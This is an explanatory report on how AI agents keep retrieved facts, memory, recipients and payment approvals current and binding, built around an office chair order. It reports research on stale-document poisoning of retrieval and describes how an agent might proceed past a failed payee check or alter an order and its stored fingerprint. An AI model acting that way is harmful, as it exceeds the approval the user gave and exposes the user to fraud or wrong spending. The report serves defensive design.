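An ETag doesn't automatically protect the order for 40 chairs. The agent reads the price at the product's web address but probably sends the order to a different one, and Jurkovikj points out that standard HTTP doesn't let a program use an ETag from one address as a condition at another. The product page's ETag can therefore protect a change to that page, but not an order based on it.

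A supplier could get around this by making "order" an action on the product itself. Microsoft's *2.2.5.5 If-Match*, part of a specification for data services, allows a condition on such actions so that they run only on the right version of a record. If the price had risen since 09:00, the supplier's server would reject the order at 09:40. Jurkovikj proposes a second label, shared by every address that depends on the same underlying data. In the draft's example, an article's web page and its data file have different ETags but share the label "article-state-v7". Both solutions have to be built by the supplier, since the agent can't make a server test a condition the server doesn't support.

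The mail server can't check whether the delivery date in the email to the client is still right, because it has no access to the supplier's date. The agent can only reread the date and send the email immediately. If the date changes once a week on average and the email leaves one second after the agent rereads it, the chance that the date changes in that second is about 1 in 600,000. The supplier can still change the date after the client has read the email.

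## How can retrieved and remembered facts be kept current?

Retrieved and remembered facts stay current only if software links each copy to its source and updates or withdraws the copy when the source changes. If a source sends no notice of changes, an expiry time limits how old a copy can get. Ranking search results by date helps less than one might expect. Correcting a stored fact also doesn't correct the totals, plans and decisions that an agent has already derived from it.

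### From the supplier's page to the agent's memory

Agents often get facts from a search index instead of the original page. In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits documents into passages and stores them in an index. When a question comes in, it finds the passages that match best and puts them in the model's context. Suppose the office keeps such an index of its suppliers' catalogues. By the time an agent uses the price of 140 euros, several copies exist, and each can fall behind on its own:

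| Copy | When the software or agent makes it | How it can fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| Index entry | every night at 02:00 | the supplier changes the price during the day |
| Cached search result | at the first search, then reused for an hour | the index has the new price, but the cache still returns the old result |
| Retrieved passage | when the agent searches | a correction elsewhere on the page is not part of the passage |
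| Context | when the search tool returns the passage | the agent works for forty minutes without searching again |
| Long-term memory | when the agent saves a note for later tasks | the agent reuses the note weeks later |

If the index entry is up to 24 hours old, the cached result up to an hour old and the context 40 minutes old, the price may be as much as 25 hours and 40 minutes old. The time stamp on the search result would account for only the last 40 minutes. Each copy of the price should therefore include the time when software last read the supplier's page directly.

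Commercial memory features can also hold outdated facts. According to Google's documentation for Gemini, changes to a user's profile can take days to appear. In OpenAI's own test, its memory feature updated outdated information correctly 75.1% of the time, up from 9.4% in 2024 (both cited in Patel, *Supersede*, 2026).

### Expiry times and updates on change

With an expiry time, software discards or refreshes a copy after a fixed period, whether or not the source has changed. If a price changes at random, on average once every m days, and the software refreshes its copy every T days, the copy is out of date for this share of the time:

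1 − (m/T) × (1 − e^(−T/m))

If a price changes once a week on average, a weekly refresh leaves the copy wrong 37% of the time, a daily refresh 7%, and an hourly refresh 0.3%. The office has to guess how often the price changes, as it does for the reliance period in a fact record.

Updating a fact when its source changes avoids this guess, but the software has to learn of the change. Liu and colleagues list several ways, including notices from the server, subscriptions and regular checks of a version number. Regular checks can miss a change that someone reverses before the next check. The index also needs updating when a page is removed, or it will keep listing a discontinued chair.

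When a fact changes, the change notice has to reach every copy of it. Re-indexing a supplier's page, for example, doesn't remove the old version from cached results, the agent's context or notes in long-term memory. The software can find those copies only if it recorded where each one came from.

### Four dates for one price

A copied price can match its source exactly and still be wrong. Suppose the supplier publishes a price list on 20 May that gives 140 euros until 31 May and 155 euros from 1 June. On 3 June, an agent retrieves the line with the 140-euro price. The page hasn't changed, so the observation isn't stale under Liu and colleagues' condition, but the price no longer applies.

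| Date | In this example | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 20 May | when the supplier issued the list |
| Indexing | 25 May | the copy matched the page on that day |
| Retrieval | 3 June | when the passage entered the context |
| Period for which the price holds | until 31 May | the price doesn't apply on 3 June |

Only the date in the last row determines which price to use. The other dates are usually easier to find, which makes it tempting to use them instead, for example by assuming that the most recently published page is correct.

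### What an outdated passage does to an answer

Models often follow an outdated passage even when they would have answered correctly without it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, where an official source once supported one answer and now supports another. They asked each question without a passage, kept the ones a model got right, and asked those again with a passage based on the older source.

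With a neutral prompt, the outdated passage turned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's into wrong ones. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, this rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 failed 74 of the 83 medical questions it had previously answered correctly. Models followed matching up-to-date passages 97% to 100% of the time, so they did not distinguish well enough between current and outdated passages.

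Retrieving the current version of a fact doesn't always help if the outdated version is retrieved too. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models lists of numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaces a lower one. For each of 74 questions, the models saw four statements, including the newest relevant one. When the other three were unrelated, both models answered every question correctly. When the outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the newer Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the model gave the outdated value.

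On a set of 100 questions, retrieving more text lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy from 45% with about 4 statements to 32% with 34, although the newest statement was always included. The test may exaggerate the problem, because many of the outdated values were true in the real world and the new ones were invented. In one case, the expected answer was that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, although an earlier statement had correctly named Beaumarchais. A model would not have learned the price of a particular chair in training, so an outdated price may interfere less.

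Ordinary search doesn't filter out old versions, because an outdated passage about the chair's price matches a question about that price as well as a current passage does. In *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, the retrieval models returned outdated passages with hit rates above 50%. Outdated passages also did far more harm than irrelevant ones. Adding six irrelevant passages changed the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 1%.

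Models do much better when they get the period for which a fact holds. For 50 of their reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old passage the same and changed only the date of the question, so that the passage was valid in one version and outdated in the other. They measured

gap = share of old answers while the passage is valid − share of old answers afterwards

A model scores 0 if it always follows the passage and 1 if it switches at the right moment. With dates alone, the models changed their answers only a little. When the prompt also gave the old rule's end date, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

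If the end date is known, software can also compare it with today's date before the passage reaches the model. On 3 June, it would drop the line with 140 euros and pass on only the one with 155.

### When ranking by date misleads

Putting newer passages first is a simple remedy that can help. Ahmed and colleagues ranked passages by relevance, date and signs that one document replaces another. This reduced the share of correct answers lost to outdated passages by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but only when the dates were reliable.

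Dates on web pages are often unreliable. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, point out that most page updates are minor, and that fixing a typo can reset the "last updated" date. To test whether misleading dates affect how models rank text, they had seven models rank 100 passages by relevance, then rank them again with false publication dates added. The top passage was dated 1926, the next 1927, and so on up to 2025 for the last.

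All seven models, which are now old, moved passages with newer dates up, in one case by 95 places. The average date in the top ten became up to 4.78 years newer with Llama 3 8B, but only 1.3 to 1.4 years newer with GPT-4o. Neighbouring passages were dated one year apart, so a shift of 4.78 years means the new top ten came from about five places further down on average. Some of this may be ordinary reshuffling, because the top ten started with the oldest dates and any change would have made it newer. A more direct test used pairs of equally relevant passages. When the preferred passage got an old date and the other a new one, models reversed up to 25% of their choices on average.

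For the chairs, a reseller's page from yesterday might repeat last year's price, while the supplier's list from March is still correct. A newer page could also announce a price that doesn't apply until next month. Ranking by date would put the wrong page first in both cases. Ranking by date works best among versions of the same document from the same source, where a later version normally replaces an earlier one.

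### Marking a fact as superseded

When a new value arrives, the software can mark the old one as superseded and keep it. Overwriting the old value is simpler, but the earlier price is then lost. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, compared these approaches on 100 cases, each with six stored notes and one piece of new information. For every case, they asked about the present, about the past, and about something that assumed the old fact was still true. For the chairs, the last kind of question might be "Since the chairs cost 140 euros, how many can we afford?"

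| Method | Present | Old fact taken for granted | Past | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning | 95% | 28% | 100% | 74% |
| Search by meaning and date | 100% | 39% | 95% | 78% |
| A model rewrites the old notes | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% |
| Search with links between related notes | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% |
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

PACMI gives each note one of four labels: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. A model decides which notes the new information replaces, and PACMI marks those as superseded and follows stored links to the notes that depend on them. If the price changed, PACMI would mark the total of 5,600 euros as needing verification and the decision to order as historical only. The search favours active notes for questions about the present and older notes for questions about the past.

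Much of PACMI's lead comes from an extra model call that checks each question for an outdated assumption. Without this check, its overall score falls to 83%. The test was also easier than office use, because people had already supplied the links between notes, which software in an office would have to work out itself. Each case had only six notes, so a search had little to miss.

To explain past decisions, a record needs both the period for which a fact held and the period during which the agent believed it. tianpan.co's *The Agent That Remembers What You Took Back* (2026) recommends time stamps at both ends, so that someone can later find out what an agent believed in April and why it gave certain advice. Suppose the supplier raised the price at 09:20 and the agent learned of this at 09:40:

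| Price | Held from | Held until | Recorded at | Record replaced at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 euros | 1 March | open | 09:00 | 09:40 |
| 140 euros | 1 March | 09:20 | 09:40 | – |
| 155 euros | 09:20 | open | 09:40 | – |

To find what the agent believed at time s about the price at time t, the software looks for the row with

held from ≤ t < held until, and recorded at ≤ s < record replaced at

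For t = 09:30, the result is 140 euros when s = 09:30 and 155 euros when s = 09:45. If the agent ordered chairs at 09:30 for 140 euros each, the table shows that it followed its records correctly but that the records were out of date. The office can enter 09:20 as the time of the change only if the supplier publishes it. Otherwise the office knows only that the price changed between 09:00 and 09:40.

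### How Concord repairs the context

Concord, by Liu and colleagues, applies the idea of linked copies to the agent's context. It works in three steps:

1. **Registration.** When a tool result enters the context, Concord stores its source, the version, the part of the source the agent read, and the result's place in the context. It keeps the links in both directions, so it can start from a changed file and find every affected result, including those held by other agents.
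2. **Invalidation.** When the source changes, Concord checks whether the change overlaps with the part the agent read. If it does, Concord marks the result as stale.
3. **Reconciliation.** Concord then applies a policy. It can replace the old text, add a warning, leave the text out of later prompts, or make the agent read the source again.

In the tested version, Concord replaces the text directly if the edit is small. An edit is small if the old and new text are at least 78% similar, or if the length stays the same and the number of changed tokens is at most two or a fifth of the total, whichever is more. For larger edits, Concord removes the old text from the prompt and instructs the agent to reread the file.

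The test, ConcordBench-Pioneer, has 40 questions that require an agent to combine facts from several files. Before each run, software changes a fact in the files. As soon as the agent has read the false version, the software restores the original, and the correct answer is based on the restored file. The researchers compared Concord with giving the agent no help, alerting it that a file had changed, and requiring it, before answering, to use a tool that showed the old and new text. They also ran the questions without changing the files.

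| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 correct, 590,000 tokens | 15 correct, 409,000 tokens | 24 correct, 563,000 tokens |
| Alert | 26 correct, 610,000 tokens | 23 correct, 431,000 tokens | 31 correct, 621,000 tokens |
| Old and new text shown | 36 correct, 1,079,000 tokens | 31 correct, 663,000 tokens | 38 correct, 903,000 tokens |
| Concord | 40 correct, 503,000 tokens | 40 correct, 390,000 tokens | 40 correct, 525,000 tokens |
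| Files never changed | 40 correct, 285,000 tokens | 40 correct, 220,000 tokens | 40 correct, 411,000 tokens |

Alerts worked when the agent acted on them. In the GLM 5.2 runs, the agent answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after an alert, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't. The alert included the file's name but not its new text, so an agent that ignored it still had only the old fact.

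Across the three models, Concord used 46% fewer tokens than the tool that showed both versions. But token counts may understate how much computation Concord needs, because after an edit near the start of a long context, the provider must recompute the rest.

Forty correct answers out of 40 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. The prototype also detects only edits made through the agent's own editing tool. It would miss a person's edit to the file in another program or a supplier's change to a web page, unless someone built a way to monitor those sources.

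### Conclusions that outlast the fact

Concord doesn't repair summaries, plans or decisions that the agent derived from the old text. If it replaces the price of 140 with 155 in the supplier's page, the agent's note "total 5,600 euros, within the limit" stays in the context. The agent then has both a current price and an outdated conclusion, and it may use the conclusion because the calculation looks finished. Liu and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

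Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026), in *MEME*, measured how badly memory systems handle such knock-on changes. In one of their conversations, a user explains that a diagnosis of high blood pressure would mean switching to a particular medicine, and later reports that diagnosis. The system should then give the new medicine, although the user never announced the switch. If the user gave no rule for the new situation, the right answer is that the medicine is now uncertain. In symbols, if v depends on a fact p that has changed to p*, then

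v* = f(p*) if the user gave a rule f, and "uncertain" otherwise

Six memory systems averaged 3% on changes with a rule and 1% on those without. A system got credit only if it also had the correct value before the change. Storage was only part of the problem, since GPT-4.1 mini scored about as low (3% and 4%) with the whole conversation in its context.

A simple text file maintained by Claude Opus 4.7 gave the best result, reaching 32% and 59% on a subset of 20 conversations. Opus wrote down what each fact depended on, and when something changed, it updated the dependent facts at once. This cost about $4.54 per conversation, roughly 70 times as much as the same setup with GPT-4.1 mini. It also reduced the system's accuracy at reproducing details word for word from 95% to 60%.

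Ordinary software can handle the simple cases without a model. If the record for the total contains the formula "unit price × 40", a program can recalculate the total whenever the price changes. Li and colleagues' task facts include a list of earlier facts that serves this purpose. Free-text reasoning rarely has such a list. A cautious program could treat everything the agent wrote after reading the old price as doubtful, but the agent would then repeat work that had nothing to do with the price.

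It isn't yet clear how much automatic links improve answers. When Wang and colleagues stopped PACMI from following links to dependent notes, its errors rose from 3 to 11 in 300 questions, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The model usually received the new fact even without the links, because each case had so few notes.

### Remembering people whose lives change

Long-term memory is also hard to keep current because people seldom say which old facts a new one replaces. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios with this problem. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later asks for advice about a broken leg. An assistant that then plans the user's commute shouldn't suggest cycling. The relevant conversations are mixed with unrelated ones, totaling up to 150,000 tokens.

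Each scenario has three questions, which makes 1,200. In half of the scenarios, the new information concerns the same fact as the old, such as where the user lives. In the other half, it affects the old fact indirectly, as the broken leg does. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models tested, with 55.2% overall, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. The table compares Gemini with CUPMem, a memory system built by the same team:

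| Question | Gemini, same fact | Gemini, indirect | CUPMem, same fact | CUPMem, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| asks for help that depends on the fact | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini usually reported that a fact had changed when asked directly, but often failed to correct a user who assumed that it hadn't. This matters for the chair order because an office manager who writes "order the chairs at 140 euros" also assumes that the price is current.

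CUPMem decides what to do with old notes when new information arrives, rather than when a question is asked. It marks each affected note as still valid, stale, replaced or unknown, and searches related topics for other notes the change might affect. It raised GPT-4o mini's test score from 8.7% to 68.0%. LightMem, the best of five existing memory systems on the same test, shows why this step matters. It retrieved the new information for about three quarters of the direct questions, but when new information arrived and it found the old note, it marked only 3.3% of those notes for updating.

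Some scenarios require a bold inference. In one, a user who lives in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the expected answer is that the user has moved. But a real user might be on holiday, and a careful assistant would ask. The low scores therefore include some cases where the expected answer is debatable.

### Short notes and long conversations

Patel tested agents that read one conversation at a time, rewrote their short notes after each one, and could not see the conversation again. On 78 questions about facts that had changed, GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly when it could see the full conversations and 77% when it had only notes of at most 300 characters.

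With GPT-4.1 mini and a subset of 25 questions, accuracy dropped from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about 2 conversations to 48. Accuracy stayed at 28% with 24 times as much space for notes. Patel concludes that more memory doesn't solve the problem, but 25 questions are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The extra conversations were also about other things, so they added more to remember but no more changes to track.

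Many of the errors were not outdated answers. When asked where a friend called Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. The agent had lost the fact when it rewrote its notes. Marking facts as superseded wouldn't help with this kind of error, but storing them outside the notes would.

Patel also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, by rewarding it for giving the current value. In a single training run, the number of questions it answered correctly rose from 7 of 78 (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%). This suggests that agents can learn to keep better notes, though six more correct answers are weak evidence.

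### Lessons from a workplace that changes

Agents also remember how a workplace operates, such as where files belong and which approvals an order needs. Huang, Guo and colleagues tested this kind of memory in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) with ReScopeBench, a set of 352 tasks in 18 simulated workplaces, including a cinema's booking system and a course registration office. The agents save what they learn and reuse it in later tasks. A limited budget for tool calls keeps them from relearning everything for each task. At 26 points, something changes without notice, which makes some saved lessons wrong and leaves others valid. For example, a delivery folder may move while the delivery policy stays the same.

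Saved lessons raised the score of Gemini 4 Argon, the best of 20 models, from 26 to 81 out of 100. On the first task affected by a change, its score with saved lessons averaged 50. After that task, its notes contained 37.6% of the new information, and no other model recorded more. Claude Opus 5.5 recorded 33.3% and GPT-6 Astra 29.4%.

These percentages include information the agents had never learned in its old form, so Huang and colleagues looked separately at 487 cases in which an agent's notes had been right before the change. The notes contained 21% of the replacement information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth, while keeping 88% to 91% of what was still valid. The agents were thus much better at preserving valid notes than at correcting outdated ones. Part of the delay was unavoidable because some of the new information appeared only in later tasks.

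When a change occurred, GPT-5.5 used more rounds of tool calls than before, but it tried to edit its saved lessons slightly less often, 0.97 times per task instead of 1.08. An agent can find the new price of 155 euros, place a correct order, and still leave the old price of 140 in its notes for next month. If the software updates the fact record every time the agent reads the price, the correction doesn't depend on the agent editing its own notes.

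## How can a price, a recipient or an approval be made binding?

A price is binding if the seller commits to it. Otherwise, the buyer can set a maximum price and accept that the order may fail. For a recipient, the agent has to store the actual address or account, because a name can later refer to someone else. An approval is binding if software accepts only the exact order that the person saw. New payment protocols for agents put these commitments into signed messages, but a valid signature doesn't prove that an order is still correct or that anyone read it.

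### Quotes, reservations and limit prices

A seller can usually refuse an order at the price shown on its website, because many legal systems treat that price only as an invitation to order. A quote offers specific goods to one buyer on stated terms, normally until a stated time. For the chairs, it might read "40 chairs, item 7731, 140 euros each, delivery on 12 June, valid until 12:00". With this quote, an order at 09:40 still costs 5,600 euros.

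How firmly the quote binds the seller depends on the law. In Germany, an offer is binding unless the seller has ruled this out. In England, a seller can generally withdraw a quote before the buyer accepts it, even after promising to keep it open, unless the buyer gave something in return for that promise. The words "subject to change" weaken a quote anywhere. The fact record should therefore include the quote's terms as well as its price. The deadline also needs a margin, because an order sent at 11:59 may reach the supplier after noon.

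A buyer with a free quote can use it if the list price rises, or ignore it and pay less if the list price falls. The supplier carries that risk, so it may keep the quote valid for only a short time or charge a little more. An agent that can request 30 quotes in a minute and use only one gives suppliers more reason to do both.

A reservation sets goods aside until a deadline but doesn't necessarily fix the price, so a supplier could hold 40 chairs until noon and still charge 155 euros for each. A quote alone may be useless if another customer buys the last chairs first. The agent needs both, or a quote that also reserves the goods.

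A limit price is the most the buyer will pay. For the chairs it is 150 euros each, so the order goes through at 148 and fails at 155. The supplier doesn't have to keep its price fixed, but the system that accepts the order or the payment has to check the price against the limit when it does so. If the agent checks the price itself and then orders, the price can still change between the check and the order.

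| Method | What it fixes | Result at 09:40, with a list price of 155 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Quote until noon | the price and any other terms in the quote | 40 chairs for 5,600 euros |
| Reservation until noon | the stock | 40 chairs available, for 6,200 euros |
| Limit of 150 euros | the highest price | no order |

The limit should apply to the total, including delivery. Forty chairs at 149 euros each cost 5,960 euros, and a 60-euro delivery charge would bring the order to 6,020. The seller should not see the limit, because they could then raise the price to just below it.

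### The person, the address and the label

The word "recipient" can mean the intended person or company, the address or account that receives the message or money, or the label on the screen.

| | Email to the client | Payment to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Person or company | the employee who handles the chairs | the furniture company |
| Address or account | that employee's email address | the company's bank account number |
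| Label | "main contact" | the name on the invoice |

If the client names a new main contact, the label then refers to someone else. If an employee leaves and a successor takes over the mailbox, a different person reads the email at the same address, and comparing addresses wouldn't reveal the change.

A stable identifier protects against a label that later refers to something else. Suppose the customer database gives each contact a permanent number, such as C-2041, and never reuses it. The agent stores this number with the email address. Before sending, software looks up C-2041 again and checks that the contact is still active, still handles the order and still has the same address. These checks are needed because the number guarantees only that the software opens the same record, whose contents may have changed.

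Saving a mailing list's address doesn't fix its membership, because the mail server usually looks up the members when a message arrives. Suppose the manager approves an email about the client's discount to "project-team" at 09:00, when the list has 12 members, all employees. If someone adds an outside contractor at 09:20 and the email goes out at 09:40, it reaches 13 people, including the contractor.

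For a confidential message, software can look up the mailing list's members, show them to the manager and send to the 12 individual addresses. It should compare the addresses with the current list just before sending, because someone may have left the project since 09:00. For a routine notice, the list's own address is better because new colleagues should get the notice too.

### Checking the name on a bank account

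Bank account numbers have some protection against copying errors. An IBAN, the international format that European banks use, includes two check digits. To test an IBAN, software moves its first four characters to the end, replaces the letters with numbers (A = 10 up to Z = 35), and treats the result as one large number N. The IBAN is valid in form only if

N mod 97 = 1

If an agent miscopies one digit, N changes by d × 10ᵏ, where d is between 1 and 9. The prime number 97 never divides such a change, so every single-digit error fails the test. A completely different number still has about a 1 in 97 chance of passing. The test also can't show who owns the account.

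Verification of payee checks whether the recipient's name matches the IBAN. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation requires payment providers to offer it for both standard and instant transfers, as The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust not automation* explains. Banks in the euro area have had to do so since October 2025. Before the payer authorises a transfer, the payer's bank sends the name and IBAN to the bank that holds the account, which reports a match, a close match or no match, unless the check is unavailable. For a close match, the payer sees the account holder's actual name. The payer can go ahead whatever the result, and the bank then sends the money by IBAN.

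This system relies on a person seeing the warning and reconsidering. An agent might treat "no match" as just another tool message and continue, so the harness should hold the payment unless the check returns a match. Some holds will be false alarms, for instance when a shop's trading name differs from the legal name on its account. Someone can confirm the legal name once and store it with the IBAN. Businesses can also opt out of the check when they submit payments in a batch, so an office that pays its invoices this way may get no warning.

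A match doesn't prove that the invoice is genuine, because a fraudster who supplies both a name and an IBAN for the same account will also get one. So the office also needs to compare the account with the one it already has for the supplier. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2026) points out that fraudsters now need to fool only the AI that people ask for help, and that regulation has yet to adapt.

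### One amount and one payee

EU law already ties some approvals to exact content. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), most online payments require strong customer authentication, meaning proof of identity from at least two of three categories: something the payer knows, has or is. For remote payments, PSD2 also requires dynamic linking, which means that the payer must see the amount and the payee, and that changing either invalidates the resulting authentication code.

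If the manager uses a banking app to confirm a payment of 5,600 euros to the furniture supplier, the code can't authorise 6,200 euros or a payment to another company. The supplier could still deliver 39 chairs or move the date to 26 June, because the code covers neither the goods nor the delivery. When the final amount of a card payment isn't yet known, the code applies to the amount the payer agrees to block on the card, which resembles a limit price.

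When an agent pays while the manager is away, no one is there to authenticate. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard concludes that strong authentication then "becomes impossible to perform". Some payments are exempt, such as those to payees on a list the payer has approved and those made through dedicated corporate payment systems. The exemption for low-risk payments only applies up to 500 euros, so it wouldn't cover the chairs.

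A new Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will replace these rules. The Council of the EU adopted its position on the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The European Parliament still has to vote, so PSD2 remains the law in December 2026. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, and its articles on verification of payee will apply after 27 months (Mondaq, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*). Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) estimated that the rules would start to apply in the first half of 2028, but it assumed publication by early summer 2026. If the regulation is published in January 2027, most of it will apply from about November 2028.

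The new text also closes one possible way around authentication. Payments that a merchant starts under a standing agreement, such as subscriptions, can go through without the customer present. Berryman (2026) argues in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT* that a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request doesn't count as such a payment. The customer could still give a standing mandate to the merchant itself.

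### Fingerprints of approved content

Software can extend dynamic linking to the whole order with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from data. Let c be the content that the manager approved, c′ the content that the agent is about to send, and H the hash function. The action may go ahead only if

H(c′) = H(c) and the approval has not expired

With a modern function such as SHA-256, changing "12 June" to "15 June" produces a different fingerprint, so the software needs a new approval. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint protects only what goes into it, which for the chairs should include the supplier, item number, quantity, price, total, delivery date and delivery address. For an email, it should include the actual addresses, the text and any attachments.

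Several details determine whether this works:

- **One standard form.** Software might write the same total as 5600 or 5600.00, which have different fingerprints. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a set of rules for shopping through agents, avoids such false alarms by putting data in one standard form before signing, as UCP's *AP2 Mandates* specifies.
- **Protected storage.** Anyone can calculate a hash, so an agent that could change both the order and the stored fingerprint could make them match. The approval needs a digital signature or a place that the agent can't write to.
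- **Single use.** An identical second order has the same fingerprint, so the software has to mark the approval as used. Otherwise it would also cover an accidental repeat order.
- **The same content on the screen.** If a model summarises the order for the manager, the manager may approve a wrong summary while the signature covers the real order.

A failed comparison doesn't show what changed. The software should therefore keep the approved text as well as its fingerprint, so it can show the manager the difference.

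### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies these ideas to purchases. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to an industry body that develops open standards, as it explains in Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. That body, the FIDO Alliance, is using AP2 and work by Mastercard as the foundation for a standard. The authorisations in AP2 are called mandates. When the user is present, a purchase works as follows under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*:

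1. The merchant creates a checkout with the items and prices and signs it.
2. The agent prepares a Checkout Mandate for the purchase and a Payment Mandate for the money. Both contain the hash of the signed checkout.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model, shows them to the user, who approves and signs.
4. The provider of the user's card or other payment method checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential.
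5. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the checkout it signed. If the hash or any other check fails, it must return a receipt with an error.

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the merchant's signature on a cart signals that the merchant will fulfil it. A signed cart is therefore close to a quote. UCP requires the mandate to include the merchant's signature, so the buyer's side signs the merchant's commitment along with the order.

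The companies that process the payment get the hash but don't need the list of goods. They could try to guess the goods by hashing likely carts until one matched. AP2 prevents this by requiring signatures with a random part, so identical carts have different hashes.

When the user is away, the agent works from "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished order. The agent must first state its understanding of what to buy, and the user must confirm this and authenticate. Once the agent finds a suitable checkout, it signs "closed" mandates with its own key. The merchant and payment companies check that these fit within the user's limits. If the merchant isn't sure it can meet the request, it can require the user to come back and confirm.

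For the chairs, the limits could name the supplier, the item, a quantity of 40 and a maximum of 6,000 euros. The amount limit is in the Payment Mandate. The open checkout limits in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* cover only merchants and items, so a merchant that sees only that mandate doesn't learn the manager's maximum. AP2 has no ready-made limit for the delivery date. Developers can define one, but the merchant's software would have to support it.

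### Payment tokens in the Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which ChatGPT's Instant Checkout used. OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout in March 2026, but development of ACP continued, and Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* links to a version dated 17 April. According to ACP's website, the agent opens a checkout session with the merchant and can then retrieve, update, complete or cancel it.

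The agent pays with a token that has built-in limits, rather than with the card number. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* (January 2026 version) requires the token to specify a maximum amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time. The token works only once. The next table compares the token's fields with those in AP2's *Payment Mandate* and the related checkout rules.

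| | AP2, exact approval | AP2, approval with limits | ACP token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | payment_amount | amount_range, with a maximum | max_amount |
| Merchant | payee | allowed_payees | merchant_id |
| Expiry | exp, optional | exp, optional | expires_at, required |
| Link to the cart | transaction_id, the hash of the signed checkout | line_items, a list of permitted items and quantities | checkout_session_id |

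### What happens when the cart changes?

The last row of the table matters most when the cart changes. An AP2 hash identifies the contents of a checkout, so a new price creates a new hash and the old approval no longer matches. An ACP token instead identifies the session, which can keep the same ID while its contents change. The table below shows what each set of limits allows, assuming a maximum of 6,000 euros in the two right-hand columns.

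| Change after approval | AP2, exact approval | AP2, approval with limits | ACP token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises to 148 euros, total 5,920 | needs new approval | allowed | allowed |
| Price rises to 155 euros, total 6,200 | needs new approval | refused | refused |
| Another chair at the same price | needs new approval | refused if the mandate lists the item | allowed |
| Delivery moves to 26 June | needs new approval if the checkout includes the date | allowed | allowed |

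"Allowed" means only that the mandate or token doesn't prevent the purchase. The shopping app may still ask the user about a changed cart. Setting the token's maximum to 5,600 euros would also block a purchase at any higher price, but not a switch to a different chair at the same price.

AP2 leaves the commerce protocol to specify how the agent and merchant update a checkout. After a change, the agent needs a newly signed checkout. The user has to sign again if they approved an exact checkout, but if they approved limits, the agent can sign the new version itself once it has a receipt showing that the merchant or payment company rejected the previous attempt. Without this requirement, an agent could use one mandate for several different orders. If the receipt gets lost, the agent has to find out what happened to the first order before it tries again.

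*Agentic checkout*, the documentation of a small payment-wallet project for ACP, describes a wallet that also checks the cart's contents. The agent gives the wallet a session ID and a maximum amount. The wallet then fetches the cart directly from the merchant instead of relying on the agent's description. Before paying, it checks the types of goods, the price per item, the merchant's web domain and the total. This protects against both copy drift and price changes since the agent last looked. It would detect a different chair only if the new chair failed one of these checks.

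### A valid signature on an outdated cart

Suppose the supplier signs a checkout for 40 chairs at 140 euros at 09:00, and the manager approves it at 09:05. The supplier raises the price at 09:20, and the agent submits the order at 09:40. Every signature and hash still matches. The supplier's checks in AP2 compare the mandate with the checkout it signed, not with its current price list, so the order passes at 140 euros.

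For the price, this is what the buyer wants. A supplier that doesn't want to honour old prices has to set an expiry time or refuse the order in its own software. AP2 recommends that open mandates last only as long as the task requires. In its examples, open mandates expire after an hour, while closed mandates have no expiry time.

An outdated cart can also harm the buyer. If the client cancels the project at 09:20, the signature still authorises 40 chairs. If the signed checkout has no delivery date, the supplier can move delivery to 26 June without causing a mismatch. AP2 doesn't specify what a checkout must contain, and its example lists the price, "Standard Shipping" and a returns policy but no delivery date. A buyer who needs the chairs by 12 June has to get that date into the checkout before anyone signs it.

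### Mandates that allow too much

A broad mandate saves the user from repeated approvals, but the limits may allow far more than the user had in mind. An AP2 mandate could permit a payment of up to 6,000 euros every month for a year. Each order would pass the limit, and together they could cost

12 × 6,000 = 72,000 euros

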